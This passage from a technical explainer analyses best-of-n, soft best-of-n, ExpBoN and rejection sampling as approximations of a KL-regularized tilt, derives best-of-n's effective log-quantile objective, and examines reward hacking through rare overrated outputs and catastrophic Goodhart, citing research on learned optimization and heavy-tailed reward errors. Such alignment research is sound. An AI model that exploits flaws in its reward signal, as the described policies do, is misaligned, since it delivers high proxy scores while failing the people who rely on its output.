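where C is the average density ratio of the tilt over its own outputs, the same coverage measure that Huang and colleagues use. For large n, the bound shrinks like 1/n. In the three-answer example C is 1.75, so the bound is 0.17 nats at n = 4, while the actual KL is 0.037.

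The paper also states that the 1/n rate cannot be improved, but this appears to be a mistake. For a case with two outputs, it gives the KL as (C − 1)/n, which is larger than the paper's own upper bound. With finitely many outputs, each output's probability under soft best-of-n has a relative error of order 1/n. KL grows with the square of small errors, so the KL falls as 1/n². In the three-answer example, it is 0.125 nats at n = 2, 0.037 at n = 4 and about 0.002 at n = 16, where the bound is 0.046.

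Sampling a stronger tilt takes many more draws. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper shows that the KL is at most ε if λ is at least 1/log(1 + 4nε). With ε = 0.1, 16 draws are enough for λ = 0.5, and 1,000 are enough for λ = 0.17.

Soft best-of-n can miss the intended tilt and still achieve a near-optimal trade-off between reward and KL. Soft best-of-4 at λ = 1 is close to the tilt at β = 1.5. Its KL from the reference model is 0.15 nats and its average reward is 1.139, compared with a maximum of 1.141 at that KL. Best-of-2 has a similar KL, but its average reward is about 0.02 below the maximum. Soft best-of-n also lets the user adjust the KL continuously through λ, while best-of-n allows only the KL values given by whole numbers of draws.

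### Soft selection with a flawed proxy

Aminian and colleagues replace each reward with its quantile, so that scores lie between 0 and 1, and prove that the KL of soft best-of-n from the reference model is at most

log[n/(1 + (n−1)·exp(−1/λ))].

Each competitor's weight is at least exp(−1/λ) times the winner's, so the density ratio is at most the expression in brackets. The bound can be very loose because it treats every output as if it had the largest possible density ratio. At n = 16 and λ = 1, the bound is 0.90 nats, while the true KL is about 0.04. As λ goes to zero, the bound approaches log n, which is nearly one nat above the known value for best-of-n when n is large.

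They also bound the regret of soft best-of-n relative to a policy that always returns the best output. It is at most

√ε·(√C_p + √C_t) + √(2·log(1 + (C_p − 1)/n)) + λ·log C_t.

C_t is one divided by the reference model's probability of producing a truly best output, and C_p is the same quantity for the outputs the proxy scores highest. The proxy's error ε is close to the mean squared error when λ is large and rises to the largest squared error on any output as λ goes to zero. The bound for best-of-n has no third term, but its first term uses the largest squared error. An intermediate λ can therefore give a smaller bound than best-of-n when the proxy is badly wrong on a few outputs.

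The size of the bound is less informative. Suppose the outputs the proxy scores highest and the outputs with the highest true reward each make up 1% of the reference model's outputs, with √ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.05. With 1,000 draws, the three terms are 0.20, 0.43 and 0.23, for a total of 0.86. The reference model's regret is about 0.5 on this scale, so the bound does not guarantee an improvement over the reference model.

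Aminian and colleagues also give a lower bound on the regret of best-of-n. With a perfect proxy, the regret is at least the true-reward gap between the best and second-best outputs, multiplied by the chance that none of the n draws is a best output. With an imperfect proxy, they subtract either n times the proxy's largest error or 1, whichever is smaller, so the bound soon becomes negative as n grows.

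In their experiment, OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and another language model judged how harmless the answers were. Best-of-n did well when it selected with a strong reward model. With a weak one, its harmlessness score fell at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. But all the scores with the weak reward model were between about 0.48 and 0.52, so neither the decline nor the improvement from soft selection was large.

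### Exponential noise

We can also implement soft best-of-n by adding noise to each candidate's r/λ and returning the candidate with the highest total. The noise must follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a longer right tail. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) uses exponential noise with mean 1 instead, which makes part of the output distribution exactly equal to the tilt.

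The proof uses a threshold at r_max/λ, the noise-free score of the best possible output. Exponential noise exceeds x with probability exp(−x), so a candidate with reward r exceeds the threshold with probability exp((r − r_max)/λ). This probability is proportional to the candidate's weight in the tilt, so the candidates above the threshold follow the tilted distribution exactly. Because exponential noise is memoryless, the amount by which a candidate exceeds the threshold has the same distribution whatever its reward. Each candidate above the threshold is therefore equally likely to have the highest total, so choosing the highest preserves the tilted distribution.

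The output distribution is thus a mixture. If ρ is the probability that a single draw fails to cross the line, then at least one of the n candidates crosses with probability 1 − ρⁿ, and in that case the output is an exact sample from the tilted distribution. In the three-answer example at λ = 1, C always crosses, B crosses 37% of the time and A 14%, so ρ is 0.62. With four draws, the output is an exact sample 85% of the time. Otherwise it is A or B, so the average reward is below that of the tilted distribution.

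ExpBoN needs the same draws and scores as soft best-of-n, and comes closer to the tilt in this example:

| Four draws, λ = 1 | A, B, C | Average reward | KL from the reference model (nats) | KL from the tilt to the rule (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-4 | 0.26, 0.34, 0.40 | 1.14 | 0.15 | 0.037 |
| ExpBoN | 0.22, 0.33, 0.45 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 0.013 |
| Exact tilt | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 0 |

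Liu and colleagues prove that, for any batch of candidates and any λ, ExpBoN's average reward is at least as high as that of soft best-of-n. This comparison is at equal λ, but in the table ExpBoN has also moved farther from the reference model. The highest possible average reward at its KL of 0.22 nats is 1.237, and ExpBoN gets 1.235. Both rules are about 0.002 short of the maximum at their own KL, so ExpBoN's advantage here is that it gets closer to the chosen tilt.

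For fixed λ and finitely many outputs, the KL between ExpBoN and the tilt shrinks like ρ²ⁿ. In an example Liu and colleagues calculate with ten draws, the KL from the tilt is 0.00036 nats for ExpBoN and 0.0062 for soft best-of-n. The term in the regret bound that depends on n becomes (1 − 1/C_p)ⁿ. In the example with 1,000 draws, this term is almost zero, and the total bound falls from 0.86 to 0.43. Some of that improvement may come from a sharper proof. Liu and colleagues warn that if the proxy is badly wrong, reaching its tilt faster can lower the true reward.

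If r_max is known, ExpBoN can also save computation by checking the candidates in random order and returning the first that passes the threshold, which doesn't change the output distribution. Liu and colleagues tested this in a system where a small model proposes solution steps and a larger model helps score them. With Qwen2.5-Math models, early stopping cut estimated computation by 14% with two candidates per step and 39% with sixteen. With sixteen, accuracy was 59.7%, compared with 60.1% for the version that uses soft best-of-n. The researchers had to clip part of each score to bound it from above, which introduces a bias that more candidates can't remove.

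### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling removes the limit on the number of draws. It draws one output at a time, accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), and keeps going until it accepts one. The accepted output is an exact sample from the tilt. The expected number of draws is one divided by the average acceptance probability, or

exp(r_max/β)/Z,

which is also the tilt's largest density ratio. For the three answers at β = 1 this is 7.39/2.79 ≈ 2.6 draws.

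The sampler remains exact if we replace r_max with any higher number, but it takes longer. If we knew only that rewards never exceed 5, the same tilt would take 53 draws on average. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a worst case of exp(2b/β) draws for rewards between −b and b. With b = 5, that is about 22,000 draws at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.5. If rewards have no upper bound, as when they follow a bell curve, the method can't be exact.

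If the bound is too low, the sampler accepts every output above it and so returns the best ones too rarely. But if the reference model's outputs seldom exceed the bound, the error can be small, and the sampler may need far fewer samples than with a bound that no output exceeds. Madhow and colleagues learn such bounds from data, with a parameter that sets how often outputs may exceed them.

### The cost of exact tilting

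No rule that returns one of its draws can sample the tilted distribution exactly with fewer draws on average than rejection sampling with a tight bound. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as probable as it is under the base distribution. Similarly, any rule that returns one of its draws, even one that decides when to stop as it goes, can make an output at most N times as probable, where N is its expected number of draws. To sample the tilted distribution exactly, N must therefore be at least the largest ratio of tilted to base density, which is the expected number of draws that rejection sampling needs.

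Approximate rules can use fewer draws, but the same limit keeps their KL from the reference model at or below the logarithm of the expected number of draws. To move K nats, they need at least e^K draws. The table shows what this means for bell-shaped rewards, where the tilt's C is e^(2K):

| KL of the tilt (K, nats) | Minimum draws to move K nats | Best-of-n draws to move K nats | Draws that guarantee soft best-of-n is within 0.1 nats of the tilt |
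|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 19 | 510 |
| 5 | 148 | 402 | 210,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 60,000 | 4.6 billion |

The last column comes from the upper bound on the KL, so soft best-of-n may need fewer draws in practice than it lists. At large K, best-of-n needs only about e times the minimum number of draws, but it generally samples a different distribution from the tilt by the raw reward. The exceptions are special cases such as the reward distribution in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. ExpBoN can also need many draws despite its exponential convergence. The chance that a draw crosses the line is one divided by the tilt's largest density ratio, so the guarantee is weak until n is several times that ratio.

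All of these methods reweight the reference model's outputs, so they need enough samples to include the outputs that the tilt favors. Tilting each step of generation instead of the finished output can reduce the sampling needed, because the compute for the steps then adds up instead of multiplying. Madhow and colleagues do this for diffusion models, which turn noise into an output over many steps, and their theory also covers ordinary language models. On a two-dimensional toy problem, their method with learned bounds used 12.5 times fewer model queries than rejection sampling and 7 times fewer than best-of-n for similar results. With a diffusion language model, it used 20% to 40% fewer than best-of-n.

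Sampling the exact tilt step by step requires the soft value of every partial output, which is the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish it. In practice, a network has to estimate these values. The guarantee of Madhow and colleagues multiplies the estimation error by exp(2b/β)/2, which is about 200 for rewards between −3 and 3 (b = 3) at β = 1. Guaranteeing a total variation distance below 0.1 from the tilt would then require a combined error below 0.0005 in the soft values. Tilting step by step can therefore avoid an exponential number of draws, but the error it can tolerate shrinks exponentially with b/β, at least in the worst case the proof allows.

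## What objective is a best-of-n system optimizing?

Best-of-n has exactly the same output distribution as a KL-regularized maximizer of the log reward quantile. This objective depends on rewards only through how they rank the outputs. It is rescaled for every prompt, and it differs sharply between poor outputs but hardly at all between the best ones. It also depends on the reference model, so the reward function alone doesn't determine what the system optimizes. Every policy is optimal for some reward, so this description is informative only if it is simple and predicts what happens when n or the prompt changes. The log quantile mostly meets that standard, and the raw reward does not.

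### Reading an objective off a policy

The formula for the exponential tilt gives the best policy for a known reward. Solving it for the reward gives the reward for which a known policy is best:

β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + a constant for each prompt.

Inferring a policy's effective objective from its behavior is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, the general task of working back from behavior to a reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for objectives with an entropy bonus, the rewards compatible with a policy are exactly a multiple of log π plus terms that depend on the state. An entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. If a whole answer counts as one decision, the state-dependent terms reduce to a constant for each prompt. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement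 Learning* (2023) also allows a KL penalty with any chosen reference policy.

The value of β is a convention, because doubling both β and the reward leaves the policy unchanged. With β = 1 and a continuum of outputs, the log-quantile identity from earlier gives best-of-n the effective objective

(n − 1)·log F.

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) ask which objective best-of-n is optimal for and arrive at nearly the same one.

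The simplified objective defines F as the share of outputs that score strictly lower. Counting only strictly lower scores makes no difference for a continuum of outputs, but it has a large effect when there are only three answers. At n = 4, the objective's optimum never returns A, while best-of-4 returns it 6% of the time. The optimum returns C 73% of the time, compared with 59% for best-of-4.

### Only the ranking matters

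Any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves F, and therefore best-of-n, unchanged, but it can change the KL-regularized optimum. For example, replacing each reward r with eʳ − 1 turns rewards of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1.72 and 6.39. At β = 1, the optimum then returns C 98% of the time instead of 53%, and its KL divergence from the reference model rises from 0.32 to 1.50 nats. Best-of-4 returns C 59% of the time with either set of rewards.

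The transformation can differ from prompt to prompt. A developer could square the (positive) rewards on one prompt, take their logarithms on the next and add a million to them on a third, and best-of-n would return the same answers. Two reward functions that rank the answers to each prompt in the same order are therefore the same objective for best-of-n, however much the gaps between rewards differ.

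Best-of-n therefore uses only what people's pairwise comparisons can establish without further assumptions. Amini and colleagues suggest this may also reduce sensitivity to outliers, which the next section examines. The drawback, as with flawed proxies, is that best-of-n ignores any real information in the gaps between reward scores.

### Each prompt has its own scale

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines an answer's calibrated reward as its reward quantile, with ties counted as half. Calibrated rewards are on the same scale for every prompt, which is why best-of-n has the same KL on every prompt, as shown earlier.

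Raw reward-model scores are not on a common scale across prompts. Balashankar and colleagues used a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons to score 100 reference answers to each of 10 prompts, then compared the scores with their ranks. The scores departed from the ranks on most prompts, by an amount that varied with the prompt. A half-point difference might separate the best answer from the median on one prompt and two mediocre answers on another.

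In terms of raw reward, best-of-n therefore implies a penalty per nat of KL, β, that varies from prompt to prompt. If rewards are normally distributed with σ = 1, the tilt with the same KL as best-of-16 has β = 0.52. If σ = 3, it has β = 1.57. When the answers barely differ in reward, the implied penalty is small.

### Steep at the bottom, flat at the top

The logarithm of F falls without limit as F approaches 0 and flattens as F approaches 1. The table shows the effect at n = 16. For comparison, the last column gives the density ratio from tilting by the raw reward at the same KL of 1.84 nats, assuming bell-shaped rewards.

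| Reward quantile | Effective objective, 15·log F | Density ratio, best-of-16 | Density ratio, tilt by raw reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −34.5 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.014 |
| Median | −10.4 | 0.0005 | 0.16 |
| 90th percentile | −1.6 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 99th percentile | −0.15 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 99.9th percentile | −0.015 | 15.8 | 59 |

Moving from the 10th percentile to the median multiplies an output's density ratio by about 30 billion under best-of-16 and by 12 under the tilt. Moving from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th multiplies it by only 1.15 under best-of-16 but by 4.3 under the tilt. Best-of-16 almost never returns an output from the lower half of the ranking, and it gives all outputs in the top 1% nearly the same density ratio.

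The flat region shrinks as n grows. At n = 16, outputs in the top 6.5% have a density ratio within a factor of e of the maximum, and at n = 64 only the top 1.6% do.

Sessa and colleagues conclude that the log quantile discourages bad outputs more than it encourages good ones. They conjecture, but do not test directly, that this makes it more robust to errors in the reward model. Their training method uses a crude approximation of the log quantile. It compares each new output with two samples from a slowly updated copy of the model, and gives a reward of −log 16 ≈ −2.77 if the output scores below both and zero otherwise. An output at quantile F scores below both with probability (1 − F)², so its average reward is −2.77·(1 − F)². This equals log F at the median, −0.03 at the 90th percentile and −0.0003 at the 99th. Unlike log F, it never falls below −2.77, so the very worst outputs get a milder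 penalty.

The steepness at the bottom also depends on n being fixed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes a variant called best-of-Poisson, in which the number of draws is one plus a Poisson random variable with mean μ. Its quantile density is (μF + 1)·exp(μ(F − 1)), and its effective objective is μF + log(μF + 1), which stays finite for the worst output. At μ = 15, the average number of draws is 16, but an output at the median is about ten times as probable as under best-of-16 because some runs have few draws. Two systems with the same reward function, reference model and average number of draws can therefore have different effective objectives.

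### The reference model is part of the objective

The log probability of an output under best-of-n is

log π_ref + (n − 1)·log F + log n,

so the reference model's own preference for an output counts alongside its rank.

As on pass-or-fail tasks, selection does not change the relative probabilities of answers with the same score. Suppose a model writes the same subtle bug into 5% of its programs and the reward function doesn't detect it. If the buggy programs have the same distribution of scores as the others, the best-of-n output also has the bug 5% of the time.

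Best-of-n can also return a lower-ranked answer more often than a higher-ranked one if the reference model is more likely to write it. At n = 16, selection favors the best possible answer over one at the 90th percentile by a factor of 4.9. If the reference model is ten times as likely to write the 90th-percentile answer, best-of-16 returns that answer about twice as often as the best one.

The reference model also determines F, so replacing it changes the effective reward of each answer. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 raises the probability of B by 16%. Suppose a better reference model answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Best-of-4 then cuts the probability of B by 80%. B's reward is unchanged, but it is now below average for the reference model. A tilt by the raw reward at β = 1 multiplies the odds of B over A by e with either model. Best-of-4 multiplies them by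 9 with the weaker model and 25 with the stronger one.

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) uses the same quantile weights to measure how much best-of-n gains from a better reference model. The average reward of best-of-n is a weighted average of the reference model's reward quantiles, with weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ on quantile u. At n = 16, half of that weight falls on the top 4% of answers, so a better reference model helps mainly if its best answers are better.

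In practice, the model that supplies the samples has often been through reinforcement learning already. Suppose its training produced a tilt of some earlier model by a reward s with penalty β. Relative to that earlier model, the combined system has the effective objective

s/β + (n − 1)·log G,

where G is the output's quantile among the trained model's outputs. If s is the raw reward, the combined objective depends on the size of the reward gaps again, even though the selection step ignores them.

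Balashankar and colleagues ask which reward transformation s to train on when the model will be used with best-of-n. For best-of-4, neither F nor log F is the best choice, although both are nearly optimal for a model that answers once. A reward of exp(10F), which rises steeply near the top, does almost as well as the best transformation they found. This makes sense because selection already removes most poor answers, so training can concentrate on the differences among good ones. In their experiments with Google's PaLM 2 language model, rewards of this kind raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarization compared with the best competing training method, as judged by a larger version of PaLM 2.

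### Is the reward function the system's goal?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The paper distinguishes the objective used in this search from the behavioral objective, which is the one perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behavior.

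Best-of-n fits the definition of an optimizer, and its search objective is the reward function. It returns the candidate with the highest reward among the n, with no penalty for improbable text. Its behavioral objective is different because the search covers only n samples from the reference model. This objective combines an output's rank with its probability under the reference model, and the procedure never computes log F.

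The reward function is the goal of the selection step, but it only partly determines what the whole system optimizes. Selection can add at most log n to the log probability of any output, which is 2.8 nats at n = 16 and 6.9 at n = 1,000. The log probabilities of two sensible answers of a few hundred tokens can easily differ by more than that under the reference model. If the reference model's answers consistently tend toward something the reward function doesn't measure, the system's answers do too.

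### Every policy is optimal for something

A serious objection to drawing any conclusions from effective objectives is that one exists for every policy that gives some probability to each output the reference model can produce. The policy's log density ratio is a well-defined reward, and by the tilt formula the policy is the unique optimum for that reward at β = 1. This holds even for a network with random noise added to its weights, or for one that prefers answers with an even number of words. For a single prompt, the recovered reward has exactly as many free numbers as the policy, so it is just the policy written in another form.

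Hubinger and colleagues note that a bottle cap can be described as perfectly optimizing the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not determine the reward function behind it.

Amini and colleagues first write the best-of-n objective as the average log probability of the policy's outputs under best-of-n, plus the entropy of the policy. This is correct but uninformative, because any distribution maximizes an objective of this form when the reward is its own log probability. Their next step is informative because it relates the log probability under best-of-n to the reward quantile.

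The recovered reward also depends on which penalty we assume. With the χ² penalty from the discussion of flawed proxies, the optimal density ratio is linear in the reward, so the effective objective of best-of-n is Fⁿ⁻¹. This is flat at the bottom and steep at the top, the opposite of log F. The density ratios in the table hold for best-of-16 under either penalty, but the shape of its objective depends partly on measuring movement by KL.

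### Testing the log quantile

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. They acknowledge that any measure of goal-directedness must avoid the trivial result that every policy maximizes some reward fitted to it. Possible remedies are to consider only goals about things other than the system's own actions, or to penalize complicated reward functions. They also suggest that a true goal may still predict behavior when circumstances change, while a spurious one fits only the cases already seen.

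The first remedy is not available here because the reward is a function of the output itself. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very insightful. The remaining option is to require a simple reward that also predicts new cases. Cao and colleagues give a reason to expect this to work. In their setting, observing behavior under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. For best-of-n, we can vary n and the prompt.

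The easiest way to test a proposed objective is to change n. Suppose we know only that an answer is 2.92 times as probable under best-of-4 as under the reference model. Then 4·F³ = 2.92, so the answer's reward quantile F under the reference model is 0.9. Using log F as the reward, we can correctly predict that the answer will be 3.3 times as probable under best-of-16 but only 0.08 times as probable under best-of-64. A reward fitted to a noisy network's outputs would not let us predict the same network's outputs with different noise. The test also favors KL over the χ² penalty, under which the recovered reward changes from F³ at n = 4 to F¹⁵ at n = 16. With KL, it is log F both times, multiplied by a different constant.

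*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses the same structure to predict what happens when the proxy reward is flawed. Going from n₁ to n₂ draws multiplies an output's probability by (n₂/n₁)·F^(n₂−n₁), which always increases with F. Going from 16 to 64, for example, makes only the top 3% or so of outputs by proxy reward more probable. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, the average true reward can change direction at most once as n grows, so if it has begun to fall, more draws will not raise it again.

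We can compare the log quantile with the raw reward by adapting a measure from MacDermott and colleagues. They fit the strength of optimization, β, and measure how much better the resulting policy predicts behavior than random choice does. If we replace random choice with the reference model, the maximum score is the system's KL divergence from the reference model. For bell-shaped rewards and n = 16, that maximum is 1.84 nats. The raw reward with the best-fitting β scores 1.56 nats, or 85% of the maximum. The log quantile scores the full 1.84 nats, and its β needs no fitting if we know n.

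The raw reward does much worse when the prompt changes. The β that fits best when σ = 1 predicts a KL of 14 nats on a prompt where σ = 3, but best-of-16 still moves 1.84. The log quantile predicts both cases correctly. (If the raw reward happens to be linear in the log quantile, as in the special case from *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, the two descriptions agree on any one prompt.)

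The log quantile is less accurate when there are few possible outputs. In the three-answer example, the reward recovered from best-of-4 predicts that best-of-16 will return C 98.6% of the time, but the true figure is 97.2%. The two differ because the correction for repeated draws changes with n.

When the better model replaces the weaker one as the reference model, the log quantile of B falls from −0.22 to −0.69, so rewards recovered from the old system give wrong predictions for the new one. The rule still works if we recompute F, so it scores answers relative to a particular model rather than by a fixed preference for some answers over others. Recomputing F takes many samples. By a bound that Balashankar and colleagues cite, there is a 95% probability that an estimate from 100 samples is within 0.14 of the true quantile for every answer at once. This is adequate near the top of the ranking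 but nearly useless for estimating log F near the bottom.

Complete data on a best-of-n system's behavior, at every n and on every prompt, would reveal only how the reward function ranks the answers to each prompt. The data would not reveal how much better the best answer is than the second-best, or whether success on one prompt is worth more than success on another.

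## What happens to rare outputs with extreme scores?

Best-of-n almost never returns an output that the reference model almost never produces, however high its score, whereas the KL-regularized optimum can return it often. Even when their KL divergence from the reference model is equal, the two policies can therefore differ by a factor of ten thousand in how often they produce a rare output that the reward model badly overrates. The limit on how often best-of-n returns rare outputs protects it from such errors, but also keeps it from finding rare outputs that deserve their high scores.

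### One output in a million

Suppose the reference model's rewards on some prompt follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except for one kind of output with probability p = 0.000001 and reward 100. It might be a string of characters that the reward model misreads. Nothing else comes close to 100, so best-of-16 returns this outlier whenever at least one of its 16 draws produces it. The probability of that is

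1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ ≈ 16p = 0.000016.

Best-of-16 has a KL of 1.84 nats, and the policy with the highest average reward on that budget is an exponential tilt. Let w be the probability that the tilt returns the outlier. Tilting multiplies the outlier's weight by exp(100/β) and the total weight of the bell curve by exp(1/(2β²)), so the odds of the outlier are

w/(1 − w) = [p/(1 − p)]·exp(100/β − 1/(2β²)).

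The KL of the tilt is

w·log(w/p) + (1 − w)·log[(1 − w)/(1 − p)] + (1 − w)/(2β²).

The first two terms measure how much probability moves between the outlier and everything else, and the third measures the upward shift of the bell curve. Setting the sum to 1.84 and solving numerically gives β ≈ 8.2 and w ≈ 0.165, which makes the three terms 1.98, −0.15 and 0.006. The optimal distribution returns the outlier about 16% of the time, ten thousand times as often as best-of-16.

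Almost all of the optimum's KL divergence comes from raising the probability of the outlier. Only 0.006 nats come from favoring better ordinary outputs, whose average reward rises by 0.12. The average proxy reward is 16.6 for the optimum and 1.77 for best-of-16. If the outlier's true reward is 0 and the other scores are accurate, the optimum's average true reward is 0.10, while best-of-16 still averages 1.77.

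Fixing the KL penalty coefficient β does worse here than fixing a limit on the KL. At β = 0.52, the KL would be 1.84 nats without the outlier. With it, the odds in favor of the outlier exceed e¹⁷⁰ to one, so the policy returns virtually nothing else, and its KL is log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats.

### Two kinds of cap

Because the density ratio is at most n, best-of-n returns any output or category of outputs with reference probability p at most n·p of the time. If each output does some amount of harm, the average harm under best-of-n is at most n times the reference model's average.

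This bound is useful for safety because a developer can establish it without knowing anything about the reward model. If three million test samples from the reference model contain no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that p is below one in a million. Best-of-16 would then fail fewer than 16 times in a million on the same mix of prompts, with any reward function.

A KL budget also limits rare events, but the limit depends on the logarithm of p. By the data-processing inequality, the first two terms of the KL above can't exceed the budget K, which implies

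w ≤ (K + log 2)/log(1/p).

The table gives the exact limits for 1.84 nats:

| Reference probability | Most that best-of-16 can give | Most that any policy within 1.84 nats can give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 16 in a thousand | 36% |
| 1 in a million | 16 in a million | 16.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 16 in a billion | 10.5% |
| 1 in a trillion | 16 in a trillion | 7.6% |

Making the outlier a billion times rarer makes best-of-16 a billion times less likely to return it, but lowers the highest probability the KL budget allows by a factor of only about five. The tilt gets closer to this limit as the outlier's reward grows. With p at one in a million, the tilt returns the outlier 0.2% of the time if its reward is 5, 11% if it is 10, and 16% if it is 100. Best-of-16 returns it 16 times in a million in all three cases.

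Best-of-n protects less against rare outputs with extreme scores when n is large. At a KL of 10 nats, which takes about 60,000 draws, it returns the one-in-a-million outlier 6% of the time. Other policies with the same KL can return it up to 76% of the time.

Repeated selection also weakens this bound. In the earlier example, an agent chooses the best of 8 candidate actions at each of 50 steps. If the reference model takes some dangerous action with probability at most p at every step, the agent takes it at least once with probability at most 50·8·p = 400p. But if a dangerous plan needs a particular choice at every step, its probability can rise by a factor of up to 8⁵⁰.

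### Catastrophic Goodhart

The example contains one outlier, added by hand. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study reward errors that produce outliers at every scale. They define the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) times that probability grows without limit for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

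In their first theorem, they prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target reward and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL below the limit. They pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for some constant c, keeping the relative probabilities the same among outputs on the same side of t. This raises the average reward by at least about c. The KL is at most about c/t times the logarithm of one over the reference probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t rises.

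Suppose rewards exceed x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1, and let c = 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the construction raises the probability of exceeding the threshold from one in a billion to 1%, which increases the average reward by 15 points at a KL of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 100,000, the same 15-point increase requires only 0.0024 nats. If rewards instead exceed x with probability e^(−x), the construction increases the average reward by 10 points at a KL of about 10 nats with either threshold.

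The formula for the tilt leads to the same conclusion. If the reward has a heavy tail, Z is infinite for every β. The supremum of the penalized objective, β·log Z, is then also infinite, so no optimal policy exists.

Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. Their proof reweights complete texts by reward and then derives the probabilities for each next token. They also prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average cannot exceed the reference model's in the limit as the policy's KL goes to zero. Together, the two results imply that there are policies whose average proxy reward goes to infinity while their KL goes to zero and their true reward is no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

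The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty the KL is more likely to grow than to vanish. They are more worried about training that adjusts β to hit a KL target, as Ziegler and colleagues sometimes did. They expect such a policy to keep its rare exploits and make them more extreme, while its ordinary outputs get worse to keep the KL on target. The optimum in the one-in-a-million example follows the same pattern.

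Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward do much less damage. Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimum's true reward then grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided the true reward has no maximum. Independence gives a short argument for this. The factor exp(proxy/β) splits into exp(true reward/β) times exp(error/β), so the tilt changes the distribution of true rewards exactly as it would with a perfect proxy. The error only uses up KL. (The argument needs tails that fall faster than any exponential, as a bell curve's do. With an exponential tail, Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.)

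### The tails of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were close to a bell curve. Starling's scores for the random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

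Random sampling is a weak test for rare events. If one in a million of Llama's outputs were an outlier, 16,000 samples would contain none 98% of the time. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method that attackers use to find prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. This is reassuring, although the search covered a tiny part of a space with more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences.

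A light-tailed proxy suggests light-tailed errors, but it doesn't show that the errors are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues doubt that they're independent, because OpenAI found in 2022 that true reward fell under heavy optimization, which wouldn't happen if the errors were both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example of how dependence can matter, in which the true reward is normally distributed and the proxy's error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is correct on average for outputs of every quality, yet nearly all of its highest scores come from errors on mediocre outputs. They say the average true reward of those outputs goes to 0 as the score rises. It actually goes to 1, because an output with a true reward near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach a given score, but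 either way it levels off.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. Best-of-n has this bound automatically, because its effective reward, the log quantile, never exceeds 0. But bounding a reward can discard important information. In trading, for example, true profits are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

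El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the gap between goal and measure is decisive. They study the correlation between the two in the limit of strong optimization and prove that long tails make optimizing the measure more likely to harm the goal.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) chooses a selection rule for each prompt based on the tail of its score distribution. It uses "heavy tail" in a different sense, assuming that scores lie between 0 and 1 and calling a tail heavy when many outputs score near the maximum. With its tail parameter at 10, 79% of outputs score within 0.1 of the maximum, and at 0.1, only one in ten billion does. When many outputs score near the maximum, the analysis favors the cautious χ² penalty, because exponential weighting concentrates on score differences that the proxy may have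 wrong. When very few do, it favors exponential weighting, which is better at picking out rare high scorers.

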